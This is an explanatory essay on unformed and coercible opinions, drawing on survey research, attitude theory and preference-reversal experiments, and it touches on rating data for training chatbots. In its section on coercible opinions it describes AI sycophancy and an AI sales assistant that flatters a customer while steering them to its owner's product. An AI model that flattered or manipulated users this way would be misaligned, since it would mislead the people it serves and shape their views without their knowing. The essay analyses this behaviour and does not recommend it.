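# Unformed opinions and preferences, and how framing, context and AI systems shape them

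## What it means to have an opinion or a preference

An unformed opinion is one that a person has not yet worked out, often because the matter has never come up. The person can still give an answer when asked. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have studied such answers for about sixty years, mostly by changing a question's wording or setting and checking whether the answers change. More recently, researchers have run similar tests with AI systems, which can phrase a question and also argue with the answer.

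Suppose a pollster phones a woman named Marta and asks whether she favours replacing her city's property tax with a land value tax, which taxes owners on the value of their land but not anything built on it. Marta has never heard of the idea. She thinks of her landlord, then of the vacant lot at the end of her street, and says she is in favour, so the pollster records her as a supporter.

If Marta supports the tax, she has an opinion about it. An opinion is an evaluation of an issue, person or policy, for or against, and "attitude" means the same thing here. A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them, such as land tax first, property tax second and sales tax third. Considerations are reasons, facts or feelings that incline a person to one side, as the landlord and the vacant lot do for Marta. We can't tell from the interviewer's record whether she had any opinion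 before the phone rang.

### Stored or built on the spot

Economists have traditionally assumed that her ranking already exists. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) sets out their assumptions. Here x ≽ y means "Marta wants x at least as much as y". Her preferences are complete if, for any two taxes x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (both, if she is indifferent). They are transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. If both conditions hold and the list of options is finite, each option x can be given a number u(x), its utility, so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Choosing what she most prefers then means picking an option with the highest utility.

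A further assumption, invariance, connects the ranking to Marta's answers. The order must not depend on how the options are described or how the question is asked. For example, choosing between two things should give the same order as putting a price on each. If Marta ranks the land tax first under one wording and last under an equivalent one, no single u fits both answers.

Most pollsters work with a looser version of the same picture, in which respondents hold views and report them with some error. Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, calls this the "file-drawer" model, a term he takes from the psychologists Wilson and Hodges. In this model, when Marta is asked a question, she goes to a mental drawer and reads out what is in the file.

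Slovic thinks this is wrong for choices that are complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar, such as a career or a surgical treatment. People build these preferences while answering, rather than reading them off a "master list". They also switch methods with the task, so he borrows the phrase "adaptive decision maker" from Payne, Bettman and Johnson. Marta might start from a figure she has just heard and adjust it. She might go by the feature that seems most important and ignore the rest, cross out everything the two taxes have in common, or think up an extra reason for the one she already leans towards. Different methods may lead her to different taxes. A constructed preference is one that a person puts together in this way, from whatever comes to mind when someone asks.

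Slovic illustrates the dispute with a joke about three baseball umpires, as told by Tversky and Thaler. The first calls pitches as he sees them, which matches the pollster's picture. The second calls them as they are, like someone who knows her own preferences the way she knows the multiplication table. The third says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic sides with the third umpire, in the sense that people often form their preferences when they are asked for them.

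Schwarz extends the claim from hard choices to all attitudes. He argues that evaluation exists to guide action, so it should respond to the current situation, and that an answer can stay the same over time without being stored. If Marta thinks of the landlord and the vacant lot in both March and June, she will give the same answer each time, even though she forms it anew. Schwarz sees no reason to posit a stored attitude as well if general principles of judgment can explain both the steady answers and the changing ones.

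Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, doubts that people construct every evaluation from scratch. For him an attitude is a link in memory between an object and a summary evaluation of it, and is no more mysterious than knowing that ants are small. He argues that the pure construction view leads to a regress. Marta likes the land tax because it would hit people who sit on empty lots, which she counts as good. If she must also build that judgment from further features, and evaluate each of those from scratch, the process never ends, so some evaluation from past experience must already be stored in memory. Fazio also questions why a mind would discard the results of its earlier work. A child counts two red balls and two blue ones to reach four, but with practice simply knows the sum. Schwarz and a co-author had already conceded in 2001, in a passage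 Fazio quotes, that always computing from scratch is unrealistic, since people can remember that a film was boring when they recall nothing else about it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schwarz lets a remembered evaluation serve as one input to a new judgment, and Fazio accepts that people construct an attitude when they have none to retrieve. Others take intermediate positions. Tourangeau, for example, proposed that people keep a fairly stable store of beliefs and sample from it differently on different occasions. Schwarz doubts that any critical experiment could decide the matter, because a defender of stored attitudes can treat every shift as variation around a stable average, while a constructionist can treat every steady answer as repeated construction from the same materials. In the handbook chapter *Attitudes*, Tormala and Rucker (2025) report a general consensus that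 people can store and retrieve attitudes, though they may construct some anew. On that mixed view, the useful question is how far a particular person has formed a particular opinion.

### Four tests

Nobody can inspect Marta's memory directly, so researchers look for patterns in what she says and does. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, draws on earlier survey research to list four marks of a genuine preference. An opinion with all four is well formed.

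One is stability over time. If the interviewer calls back in three months, Marta should give much the same answer. Erber, Hodges and Wilson note that most definitions of an attitude go further and require it to persist. This test can err in both directions. Marta may give the same answer only because the same things happened to be on her mind both times, or change it because she has since read a book on land taxes, which hardly shows that her earlier view was empty.

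Marta should also give the same answer to equivalent wordings of a question. If 10 in 100 households would pay more under the new tax, then 90 in 100 would pay the same or less, and her answer should not depend on which figure the interviewer mentions. Two such wordings are called equivalence frames. An emphasis frame stresses one aspect of the issue, such as the tax's effect on elderly homeowners, and may tell Marta something new. If she changes her answer after hearing it, that is not evidence that her opinion was badly formed.

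Another test is whether an opinion fits the person's related views. Marta's support for a land tax should fit what she thinks about landlords, housing and taxes in general. This is probably the loosest of the tests, since someone who dislikes most taxes can have a good reason for favouring this one.

The remaining test is whether the opinion predicts behaviour, such as whether Marta votes for the tax in a referendum. Fazio warns against making this part of the definition of an attitude. If an attitude had to show in conduct to count as one, nobody could ask why people sometimes act against their attitudes. They often have ordinary reasons to, like the homeowner in Tormala and Rucker's example who likes solar panels but cannot afford them, or whose neighbours disapprove. Tormala and Rucker also point out that a general attitude is a poor guide to a single act. Someone fond of Yosemite National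 Park may not visit it, because the visit involves a long drive and crowds. It is therefore fairer to compare Marta's vote with her attitude towards voting for this tax than with her attitude towards fairness.

These tests don't settle the argument between Fazio and Schwarz, because an opinion could pass all of them whether Marta retrieves it each time or rebuilds it from the same considerations.

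### From non-attitude to settled preference

Opinions pass these tests to different degrees, so we can place them on a scale. The lowest point is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. Marta would have given one if nothing had come to mind and she had said "in favour" to be polite. Pollsters have collected such answers even about laws that do not exist. A constructed preference, like Marta's actual answer, is higher on the scale. The interviewer can learn something about what matters to her from her thought about the vacant lot, even if another wording would have brought other considerations to mind and changed her answer. The highest point is a settled preference, which stays the same across occasions and wordings.

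The line between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is blurred. Ghafouri and colleagues say a non-attitude arises when the material gives a person no plausible basis for a preference, and a constructed preference arises when the material raises real considerations that pull in different directions. They admit that the categories overlap. Fazio describes a continuum between attitudes and non-attitudes, based on memory. He puts anyone without a stored evaluation at the bottom, including people who could form one if pressed. By his measure, Marta had a non-attitude when she picked up the phone and constructed an attitude during the call.

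He adds that people remember the judgments they construct, and that each judgment strengthens the link in memory and moves the person up the scale. If so, Marta finishes the call with slightly more of an opinion than she had before it, and whatever biased her answer may also bias what she remembers the next time someone asks.

Faults in the question itself are a separate problem from non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who are asked whether a chatbot's reply is "helpful". One rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third something a user can act on. Each may have a settled preference and apply it consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal that their scores measure different things. Marta would likewise be answering a different question if she thought a land value tax was a tax on selling land. The remedy is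 to find out how people understood the question. The distinction matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward the answers that human raters prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues found many inconsistent scores in two sets of chatbot ratings. They would discount ratings that reflect non-attitudes but fix faulty questions.

### Ambivalent, unsure, uninformed or hidden

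Several other conditions look like an unformed opinion from the outside, and ambivalence is the easiest to mistake for one. A city planner who has spent years on land taxes may see equally strong reasons for and against them. Schwarz expects her answers to be unstable, because a small shift in what comes to mind can change which side seems stronger. He also expects them to predict her behaviour poorly. She would therefore fail some of the same tests as Marta. She might also mark the midpoint of a rating scale, where indifference and ambivalence look alike, as Tormala and Rucker note. Asking both women for their reasons would quickly show the difference.

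Uncertainty is a judgment about one's own opinion. A person can hold the same view for twenty years without ever feeling sure of it, or feel quite sure of a view formed five minutes ago. Knowledge is separate from both, and how much people know about an issue can differ from how much they feel they know.

So an opinion can be firm but uninformed. Tormala and Rucker report that extreme opinions are only minimally associated with greater knowledge. They also cite McGuire's work on truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth every day. People endorse these strongly but have never had to defend them, and give way easily when challenged. How strongly someone endorses an opinion is therefore a poor substitute for the four tests.

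An opinion that someone hides can be as well formed as one they state. If Marta's landlord were listening, she might say she opposed the tax but still support it privately. Fazio cites a warning from Thurstone, who pioneered attitude measurement in the 1920s, that people misreport their attitudes out of courtesy or to avoid a quarrel. Answering is a behaviour with its own causes, so a person's answer can change with the audience while their opinion stays the same.

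### Coercible opinions, persuasion and sycophancy

A coercible opinion is one that wording, setting or another party can easily change. The term doesn't imply threat or force, and Marta faced neither. It describes a particular opinion rather than a person's character. In Fazio's example, a college basketball fan has firm feelings about many teams and coaches, while other people have none. Someone who could be talked into anything about basketball may be immovable about politics. A coercible opinion also need not be mistaken.

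The influence can also be unintentional. Slovic discusses the philosopher MacLean, who considered doctors who only supply information and let the patient decide. If patients construct their preferences from how the doctor informs them and frames the options, the doctor helps construct those preferences even if she doesn't mean to. MacLean wanted doctors to do this consciously and without dominating the patient, though he had no simple rule for how.

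"Unformed" and "coercible" should be kept distinct, because treating them as synonyms would make it true by definition that less formed opinions are easier to move, and that claim needs evidence. The definitions already overlap at one point, because an opinion that changes between equivalent wordings fails a test of being well formed and is, for the same reason, coercible by wording. A fair study has to measure how formed an opinion is in some other way, before anyone tries to move it. Attitude strength raises the same problem. The term covers how certain, important, well informed and lasting an opinion is, but Tormala and Rucker define strength itself as durability and impact, and treat certainty, importance and knowledge as separate predictors of it. If resistance to change counts as part of strength, then strong opinions resist change by definition, and a study cannot test whether they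 do.

The other party may be an AI system, whose instructions or training may push it towards persuasion or sycophancy. Persuasion is an attempt to move people towards a position the speaker has chosen. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, whatever the user's position. Suppose two users who lean opposite ways on the land tax consult the same system. A persuasive system that favours the tax will argue for it to both users, while a sycophantic one will tell each that they are right. The two can also mix, as when an AI sales assistant praises a customer's taste while steering them towards the sofa its owner wants to sell.

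Schwarz gives a reason to expect people to react differently to each, although he was writing about surveys, not AI. People examine a persuasive message closely because following someone else's agenda may not be in their interest. In a survey interview they see no agenda, so they take the thoughts a question brings to mind as their own and rely on them. A chatbot that agrees with Marta looks more like the interviewer in this respect. If she types that she supposes she is in favour, and it answers with three good reasons to be, she has little cause for suspicion because the position was hers to begin with.

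## Poll answers about a law that does not exist

Marta's tax was real, but people also give opinions on laws that do not exist. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a Public Affairs Act that the researchers had made up. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of research on such answers, reports that 33% of them took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that 26% to 31% of a national sample gave opinions on two real bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have known what was in them. In other studies, students rated ethnic groups that did not exist.

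*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010; a different Smith) found that a "significant minority" of the British public would also give opinions on policy issues that do not exist. Earlier American studies had found such answers mostly among less educated people. In Britain, they were more common among people who said they were interested in politics, but less common among people who knew more about it. The link with interest was stronger when interviewers asked about interest first. Perhaps people who have just said they follow politics find it awkward to admit they have never heard of a law.

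### Guessing from the title

Many people who answered were guessing what the law did. One of Schuman and Presser's bills was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Smith suggests that a respondent might have reasoned that they support programmes to curb inflation, that this act is one, and that they therefore support it. The logic is fine, but it rests on a wrong guess about the act's purpose, based on its name. Others went by their general feelings about government. A few may have confused the act with a real one, though Smith thinks this was rare. Some picked an answer to avoid saying "don't know".

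Guesses of this kind can look like opinions. A woman in Cincinnati who distrusts government might oppose the Public Affairs Act this year and oppose it again in two years for the same reason. Her answer would be stable and would fit her related views, so it would pass two of the four tests for a well-formed opinion, even though the act does not exist. The pollster would have learned about her view of government but recorded it as a view of the act.

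Interviewers can make it easier for people to admit that they have no view by offering "don't know" as an answer. Schuman and Presser found that explicitly offering it typically raised the share of people choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. The 1978 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, included a similar experiment in which interviewers asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. 4.7% answered "don't know" when interviewers did not mention that option, compared with 22.4% when they did. A shift of 20 to 25 points would bring the Cincinnati figure down from a third to about a tenth.

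Some people who do have views also answer "don't know." In 1956 the University of Michigan's election survey let people say either that they had no opinion on an issue or that they were unsure and it depended. Among those who took no side, about 61% had no opinion and 34% were ambivalent. Smith adds that some people keep their views private, and others may just want the interview to end. Krosnick (2002), in *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys*, argues that no-opinion answers are rarely what they appear to be.

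Testing people's knowledge doesn't solve the problem either. In one Gallup poll, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, but 25% did not know whether the budget was balanced. Only 3% knew that it was not and could say roughly how large the deficit was. People who don't know such facts can still have real opinions. Smith points out that a free-market conservative can oppose a higher minimum wage on principle without knowing what the minimum wage is.

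### The same question, two years apart

Poll questions about invented laws show that people will answer without an opinion, but not how often they do so on real issues. Converse (1964) tried to find out in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, using a panel survey in which University of Michigan interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

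On a typical question, only about 65% of people were on the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse guessed from voting records that 90% of members of Congress would have been consistent, though he had no panel of them to check. Respondents were much more consistent about which party they supported. Answers about policy were unstable after the 1950s too. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) re-examined a 1980 panel that asked about relations with Russia and the level of government services. Only about half of people gave the same answer to either question after six months, compared with the 30% or so expected by chance.

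Converse rejected the explanation that people had simply changed their minds, because the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. If opinions had been drifting, the older answers should have been worse predictors. He concluded that a hard core of the public had views that never changed, and that everyone else answered as though tossing a coin.

If six of twenty people have fixed views and the other fourteen toss a coin at each interview, about thirteen will give the same answer in two interviews. The six repeat themselves, and about seven of the fourteen match their earlier answer by luck.

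Converse tested this "black and white" model on a question about whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. He chose this question because the subject was abstract and little had happened in those years to change an informed person's mind. The correlation between the 1956 and 1958 answers was 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

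He then split the respondents into those who had switched sides between 1956 and 1958 and those who had not. Under his model, all the switchers were answering at random, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should have been uncorrelated. The others were a mixture of people with fixed beliefs and people who had answered at random but happened to give the same answer twice, and he calculated that their correlation should be 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for the switchers and 0.49 for the others.

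The other issues fitted less well, and Converse allowed for a small third group who had really changed their minds. He still concluded that large portions of the electorate "do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that politicians had fought over for years. Fewer than 20% of people had a real opinion on power and housing, and he called this group the "issue public" for that subject. Issue publics differed from one subject to the next, so someone with firm views on race might have none on foreign aid.

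### Missing opinions or vague questions

The power and housing question was not very good because it asked about two issues at once. Someone who wanted private power companies and public housing could have a clear view and still not know how to answer. They might answer with power in mind in 1956 and housing in mind in 1958.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that this sort of vagueness was the main problem. He modeled how people answer when questions and response categories are vague, estimated how much error the vagueness introduced, and applied the estimates to the principal earlier study. He found that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions and not from any failure by the respondents. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, had also rejected the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes.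 They argued that a person's answers could vary around a stable attitude.

The correlations do not show whether Converse or his critics are right, because a public in which nobody tosses a coin could produce them too. Suppose half the public leans towards private business and says so 77% of the time, because the vague wording confuses them on the other occasions. The other half leans the opposite way just as reliably. About 13 people in 20 will then give the same answer in any two interviews (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65), whether the interviews are two years apart or four.

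Even Converse's split test gives the same result for both imaginary publics in this simplified case, where there are two possible answers and each public is evenly divided. Someone who has answered once each way is as likely to have said "for" first as second, so their latest answer doesn't help predict their next one, and the correlation among switchers is again zero. Among people who stayed on one side, it is about 0.46 in both publics. A near-perfect fit to the coin-tossing model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

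More interviews would distinguish the two publics. After ten interviews, about 30% of the public with six fixed believers in every twenty people would have given the same answer every time, compared with fewer than 10% of the leaning public.

Another approach is to improve the question. If people's answers change because the question is vague, asking about power and housing separately should make almost everyone's answers steadier. If they change because many people have no opinion, better wording should steady only the answers of those who have one. Converse expected the second result because he thought the subject was so remote from most people's lives that making the question easier or harder would not have affected those answering at random.

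He also had some evidence that didn't depend on wording. He picked out people who had brought up a particular controversy, such as race, unprompted in their interviews, and looked at their answers to the set questions about it. These were far more stable and began to approach the steadiness of party loyalty. This is probably his best argument, because he identified who cared about an issue without using the stability of their answers. A question that works for people who care about the subject can't be hopelessly vague. Those people may be better at working out what a vague question means, though, so the wording and the respondent could both be at fault.

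Zaller and Feldman were dissatisfied with both sides. Nobody had explained what made an opinion more or less "crystallized", except that it was stable. Nor could anyone say what "measurement error" consisted of, though it made up half or more of the variation in typical answers.

### Sampling from a pool of considerations

In May 1987 a teacher told one of Zaller and Feldman's interviewers that the government should spend more on services because the schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher had emphatic reasons, so the answers don't seem random, but they also don't seem to express a single true opinion obscured by a vague question.

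Zaller and Feldman propose that the teacher had both opinions, or at least the makings of both. Their model has three steps:

1. Most people carry around considerations on both sides of most issues.
2. When someone asks a question, a few of these come to mind. Chance plays a part in which ones do, but people are more likely to think of something they have thought about recently.
3. People average whatever has come to mind and answer accordingly. Someone in a hurry, or who rarely thinks about the issue, may have only one consideration to go on.

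Suppose Marta has ten considerations about the land value tax, six for it and four against. When the pollster asks, three of them come to mind at random, and she goes with the majority. There are 120 ways to pick three considerations from ten. All three favour the tax in 20 of these, and exactly two do in another 60, so she says "for" in 80 cases out of 120, or 67% of the time.

Marta then hears two new arguments against the tax, which leaves her with six considerations on each side and a 50% chance of giving either answer. Her neighbour has followed the debate for years and has 60 considerations for the tax and 40 against, the same proportion Marta started with. The same two arguments barely change his chance of giving either answer.

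| | Considerations | Chance of answering "for" |
|---|---|---|
| Marta, before | 6 for, 4 against | 67% |
| Marta, after | 6 for, 6 against | 50% |
| Neighbour, before | 60 for, 40 against | 65% |
| Neighbour, after | 60 for, 42 against | 63% |

This is one reason to expect less formed opinions to be easier to change. Two arguments make up a sixth of everything Marta can now draw on, but only about a fiftieth of what her neighbour can.

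A large pool does not make the neighbour's answers steadier from one interview to the next, though. Marta, who has a 67% chance of saying "for" each time, would give the same answer in two interviews only about 56% of the time, and the neighbour would do no better. His answers would be steadier if his considerations mostly pointed the same way, or if he had more of them in mind when he answered. If five came to mind instead of three, his chance of saying "for" would rise from 65% to 69%. Zaller and Feldman found that politically aware people usually had more to say when interviewers asked for their thoughts, and they cite two earlier studies, one by each of them, in which such people's answers varied less by chance.

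The example also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that every consideration counts equally, so Marta's dislike of her landlord carries no more weight than something she half remembers from the radio. It further assumes that she and her neighbour both take in the new arguments, but in practice people miss or reject many of the messages aimed at them. Zaller addressed this in a separate account of who receives and accepts messages.

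The most important assumption is that new considerations are no more likely to come to mind than old ones. Zaller and Feldman assume the opposite. If the two new arguments are so fresh that both always come to mind, two of the three considerations in each person's sample are against the tax, and Marta and her neighbour both answer "against" every time. The neighbour's larger pool makes no difference until the arguments are no longer fresh. If an experiment measures opinions a minute after an argument, everyone could therefore seem equally easy to move, even though a month later only people like Marta would still show the effect.

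### What the previous question brings to mind

Pollsters can bring a consideration to mind just by changing the order of their questions. In a well-known Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. Interviewers first asked a second group whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters in, and most said yes. In the second group, 73% were then willing to admit communist reporters. The obvious explanation is that the earlier question made them think about fairness, which might not have occurred to them otherwise.

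This is a context effect, since the question about communist reporters was the same each time. It can occur even when people already have opinions. A person could hold strong views about both communism and fair play, and answer according to whichever was more on their mind.

Tourangeau and colleagues found something close to this in 1989, in a study that Zaller and Feldman describe. Question order affected people who had mixed feelings about an issue and also said it was very important to them, but not other people. Among those affected, answers shifted by 19 percentage points on average, ranging from 4 on abortion to 36 on defence spending. This fits a model in which people have many conflicting considerations, and it counts against the expectation that question order works mainly on people who don't care.

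The result also complicates the use of context effects to diagnose non-attitudes. Smith doubts that a large effect reliably indicates weak opinions, as researchers have often assumed because they expect context effects to fade once people have well-formed opinions. People who don't understand a question at all may pick an answer blindly, unaffected by earlier questions, while people who understand it but are forming a view on the spot may rely on those questions heavily.

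### How well the sampling model holds up

To look at considerations more directly, Zaller and Feldman used a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. The questions covered job guarantees, aid to Black Americans and government services. Half the respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half talked about the ideas in the question before answering.

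Depending on the issue, between 36% and 48% of the people who talked after answering showed some sign of ambivalence, compared with about 75% of those who had to talk first. People whose remarks after answering all favoured one side across the two interviews gave the same answer both times in about nine cases out of ten, compared with just over half when the remarks were evenly balanced. However, people may have made some of these remarks to justify their answers, and Zaller and Feldman accept that the correlation does not prove that the thoughts came first.

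The balance of a person's remarks within a single interview barely predicted whether they would change sides. People like the teacher sounded perfectly sure in each interview. Most of the conflict appeared only when the researchers compared the two interviews, so asking people whether they feel torn would miss much of it.

Zaller and Feldman found that making people stop and think did not make their answers more stable between the two interviews, and it made less politically aware people less consistent. This contradicts the prediction that if people normally answer from a small sample of considerations, stopping to think should give them a larger sample and make their answers more reliable.

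The "don't know" problem may again explain part of this. People who answered straight away could say that they had no interest in the issue, while those who had to stop and think were not offered that option. Among the least aware, 38% of the first group gave no opinion but only 4% of the second, so the second group's answers included many from people who would otherwise have given none. But Timothy Wilson and colleagues had independently found that asking people for reasons makes their reported attitudes less reliable, especially when they know little about the subject. Their explanation is that people asked for reasons think of arguments and neglect their feelings. If so, more thought brings more considerations to mind, but a less representative set of them.

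The model also doesn't account well for people who remember a judgment but have forgotten their reasons for it. The psychologists Hastie and Park argue that people often keep a running judgment, update it as they learn things, and retrieve it when asked, which is close to Fazio's view of attitudes. Zaller and Feldman reply that nobody had yet shown this for opinions about policies, as opposed to opinions about people, and that most policy issues are too obscure for anyone to keep a running judgment about them. Looking back on the book in which he developed the model, Zaller concedes that it overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

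## Prices for bets and noises, and the effect of an added option

Most people may give unsteady answers about policy only because they have little at stake. A careless answer to a pollster about foreign aid, for example, costs them no money. But they live with the results of what they buy, sell or put up with, so one might expect them to know what they want in those cases. Psychologists tested this by asking people to value unfamiliar things, starting with bets.

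### One bet chosen, the other priced higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets like this one:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Risky bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The expected value of a bet is its average payoff per play over many plays. For the safe bet, this is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95. For the risky bet, it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. Expected value therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either bet.

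In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price they would sell each one for if they owned it. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the risky one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

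The two answers can't both come from a single ranking. Suppose Marta chooses the safe bet, then prices it at $4 and the risky bet at $7. If she prices the bets honestly, she values the risky bet as much as $7 in cash and the safe bet as much as $4. She prefers $7 to $4, so by transitivity she prefers the risky bet, but she chose the safe one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic made this into a game. A researcher sells Marta the risky bet for the $7 she says it is worth. He offers to swap it for the safe bet, and she agrees because she likes the safe bet better. He then buys the safe bet back for $4, which leaves him with both bets and $3 of her money, and he can start over. After a later experiment, the researchers interviewed eleven students who had reversed and pressed them to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about this game.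 The other two refused and insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

The students rated, on a four-point scale, how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. When they had chosen the safe bet, the average was about 3.1 whether or not they later put a higher price on the risky one, so they were not just picking between bets they saw as equal. Feeling sure of a choice is therefore weak evidence that the preference behind it is well formed.

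Carelessness does not explain the pattern either, because careless mistakes should go in both directions. In the first experiment, 42.5% of all pairs of answers were reversals the researchers had predicted, and only 3.1% were the opposite kind, where a student chose the risky bet but priced the safe one higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried a model in which each person has one true ranking of the bets and sometimes misreports it, with a separate error rate for each task. Even the best-fitting version required both kinds of reversal to be equally common.

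Another possibility was that students didn't try hard enough when the money was imaginary. In a later experiment, fourteen students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They went through every choice and every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. To encourage students to state their true prices, the researchers used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had devised in 1964. The student names a price for a bet, and the wheel produces a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the student sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise the student plays it.

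Suppose a bet is worth $4 to Marta. Her best asking price is $4, because if she asks for $6 and the wheel's offer is $5, she misses a sale she would have liked, and if she asks for $3 and the offer is $3.50, she sells for less than the bet is worth to her. Reversals were less frequent among these fourteen students than in the first experiment, but they were still common.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). A professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks, and 44 people finished it, including seven dealers. Each game took one to four hours. The biggest winner left with $83.50, and the biggest loser lost $82.75.

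| | Chose safe bet, priced risky bet higher | Chose risky bet, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling for real money | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, selling for real money | 81% | 10% |

Each percentage in the table is a share of the cases in which people chose that bet. The casino row covers only bets that were favourable to the player.

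### Why a price favours the bigger prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods for the two tasks. Someone naming a price needs a sum to start from, and the prize is the obvious one. They then adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. This hardly matters for the safe bet, because its $4 prize is already close to what the bet is worth, but the risky bet's $16 prize is far more than that bet is worth.

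Some students multiplied the prize by the chance of winning it and ignored the loss. This gives 0.99 × $4 = $3.96 for the safe bet and 0.33 × $16 = $5.28 for the risky one, so anyone who does this will price the risky bet higher even if they would rather play the safe one. In the first experiment, selling prices for the risky bets averaged $3.56 above expected value, while prices for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below it.

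People choosing between two bets don't need a starting figure, because they can compare one bet's odds and losses with the other's. One student said he had picked the bet that was more likely to pay, but that his valuation of the other changed when it "wasn't being compared with something."

The experiment with imaginary buying included 49 pairs of bets, enough to check which features affected choices and which affected prices. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the risky bet carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. Differences in the losses had no effect on prices. The larger the risky bet's prize was compared with the safe bet's, the more students priced it above the safe bet, but the difference in prizes didn't affect which bet they chose.

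This led to the compatibility hypothesis, which holds that people give a feature more weight when it is in the same units as their answer. People asked for a price should therefore give more weight to amounts of money. If they also start from the largest sum when pricing unfavourable bets, which they would pay to avoid, that sum will be the possible loss, and they should overstate how bad the bet with the big loss is.

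The casino game tested this by swapping the wins and losses in the favourable bets. In one pair, the first bet had a 7 in 12 chance of losing 17 chips and otherwise paid 7. The second had a 2 in 12 chance of losing 97 chips and otherwise paid 11. Each loses 7 chips on average. When players chose the bet with the rare large loss, they still valued it below the other bet 76% of the time.

This result rules out the explanation that people ask high prices because they hope for a bargain or enjoy playing. Either habit would have made the bet with the large loss look better, but it looked worse. The test is less clean than the one with favourable bets because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to leave out about a third of the unfavourable pairs, mostly because players had asked to be paid for one bet and offered to pay to be rid of the other.

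In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate these reversals, which they suspected came from the way psychologists ran their experiments. The stakes might have been too low for people to bother, or the word "sell" might have prompted them to haggle. Some may have been indifferent but had to pick a bet anyway. Grether and Plott paid some participants according to their answers, allowed them to say they were indifferent, and asked some for a cash equivalent without mentioning a sale. The reversals still occurred. Among people who had chosen the safe bet, 56% of prices contradicted the choice when no money depended on the answers, and 70% did when real money was at stake. Collins and James (2015) describe the effect as robust to all these variations.

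### An arbitrary number and a consistent set of prices

Lichtenstein and Slovic guessed that compatibility might matter outside gambling, for example when a jury sets damages after hearing how much the plaintiff wants. The plaintiff's figure is about the injury, and the prize is part of the bet, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, used numbers that had nothing to do with what people were valuing.

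Researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars. They then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. This is anchoring, in which a number that someone has just considered shifts their estimate towards it. Although the students' prices varied widely, they largely agreed on which products were worth more, and over 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

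The students may not have known what keyboards cost or how much they would use one, so the researchers next used an unpleasant noise, a high-pitched scream played over headphones. The noise has no market price, and people can hear it before pricing it. After 30 seconds of it, one group of the 132 participants said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, a second group answered the same question for 50 cents, and a third wasn't asked. All of them then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times each, with the pricing procedure that rewards honesty.

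The people who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40, and those with no anchor asked for 44. But within every group, prices rose steadily with the length of the noise. Across all groups, the average rose from 28 cents for ten seconds to 66 cents for a minute. An economist who saw only one group would have drawn a supply curve from its prices and mistaken it for a measure of how much people dislike noise.

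The researchers call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than one price. Suppose someone would pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one, and an experimenter asks if she would buy the average bottle for $25. That price is within her range, so almost anything can tip her answer. If she says yes, she has a precedent for valuing the average bottle at $25 or more, and the rare one at more than that. Her later prices will all be consistent with her first answer, even though she could easily have said no.

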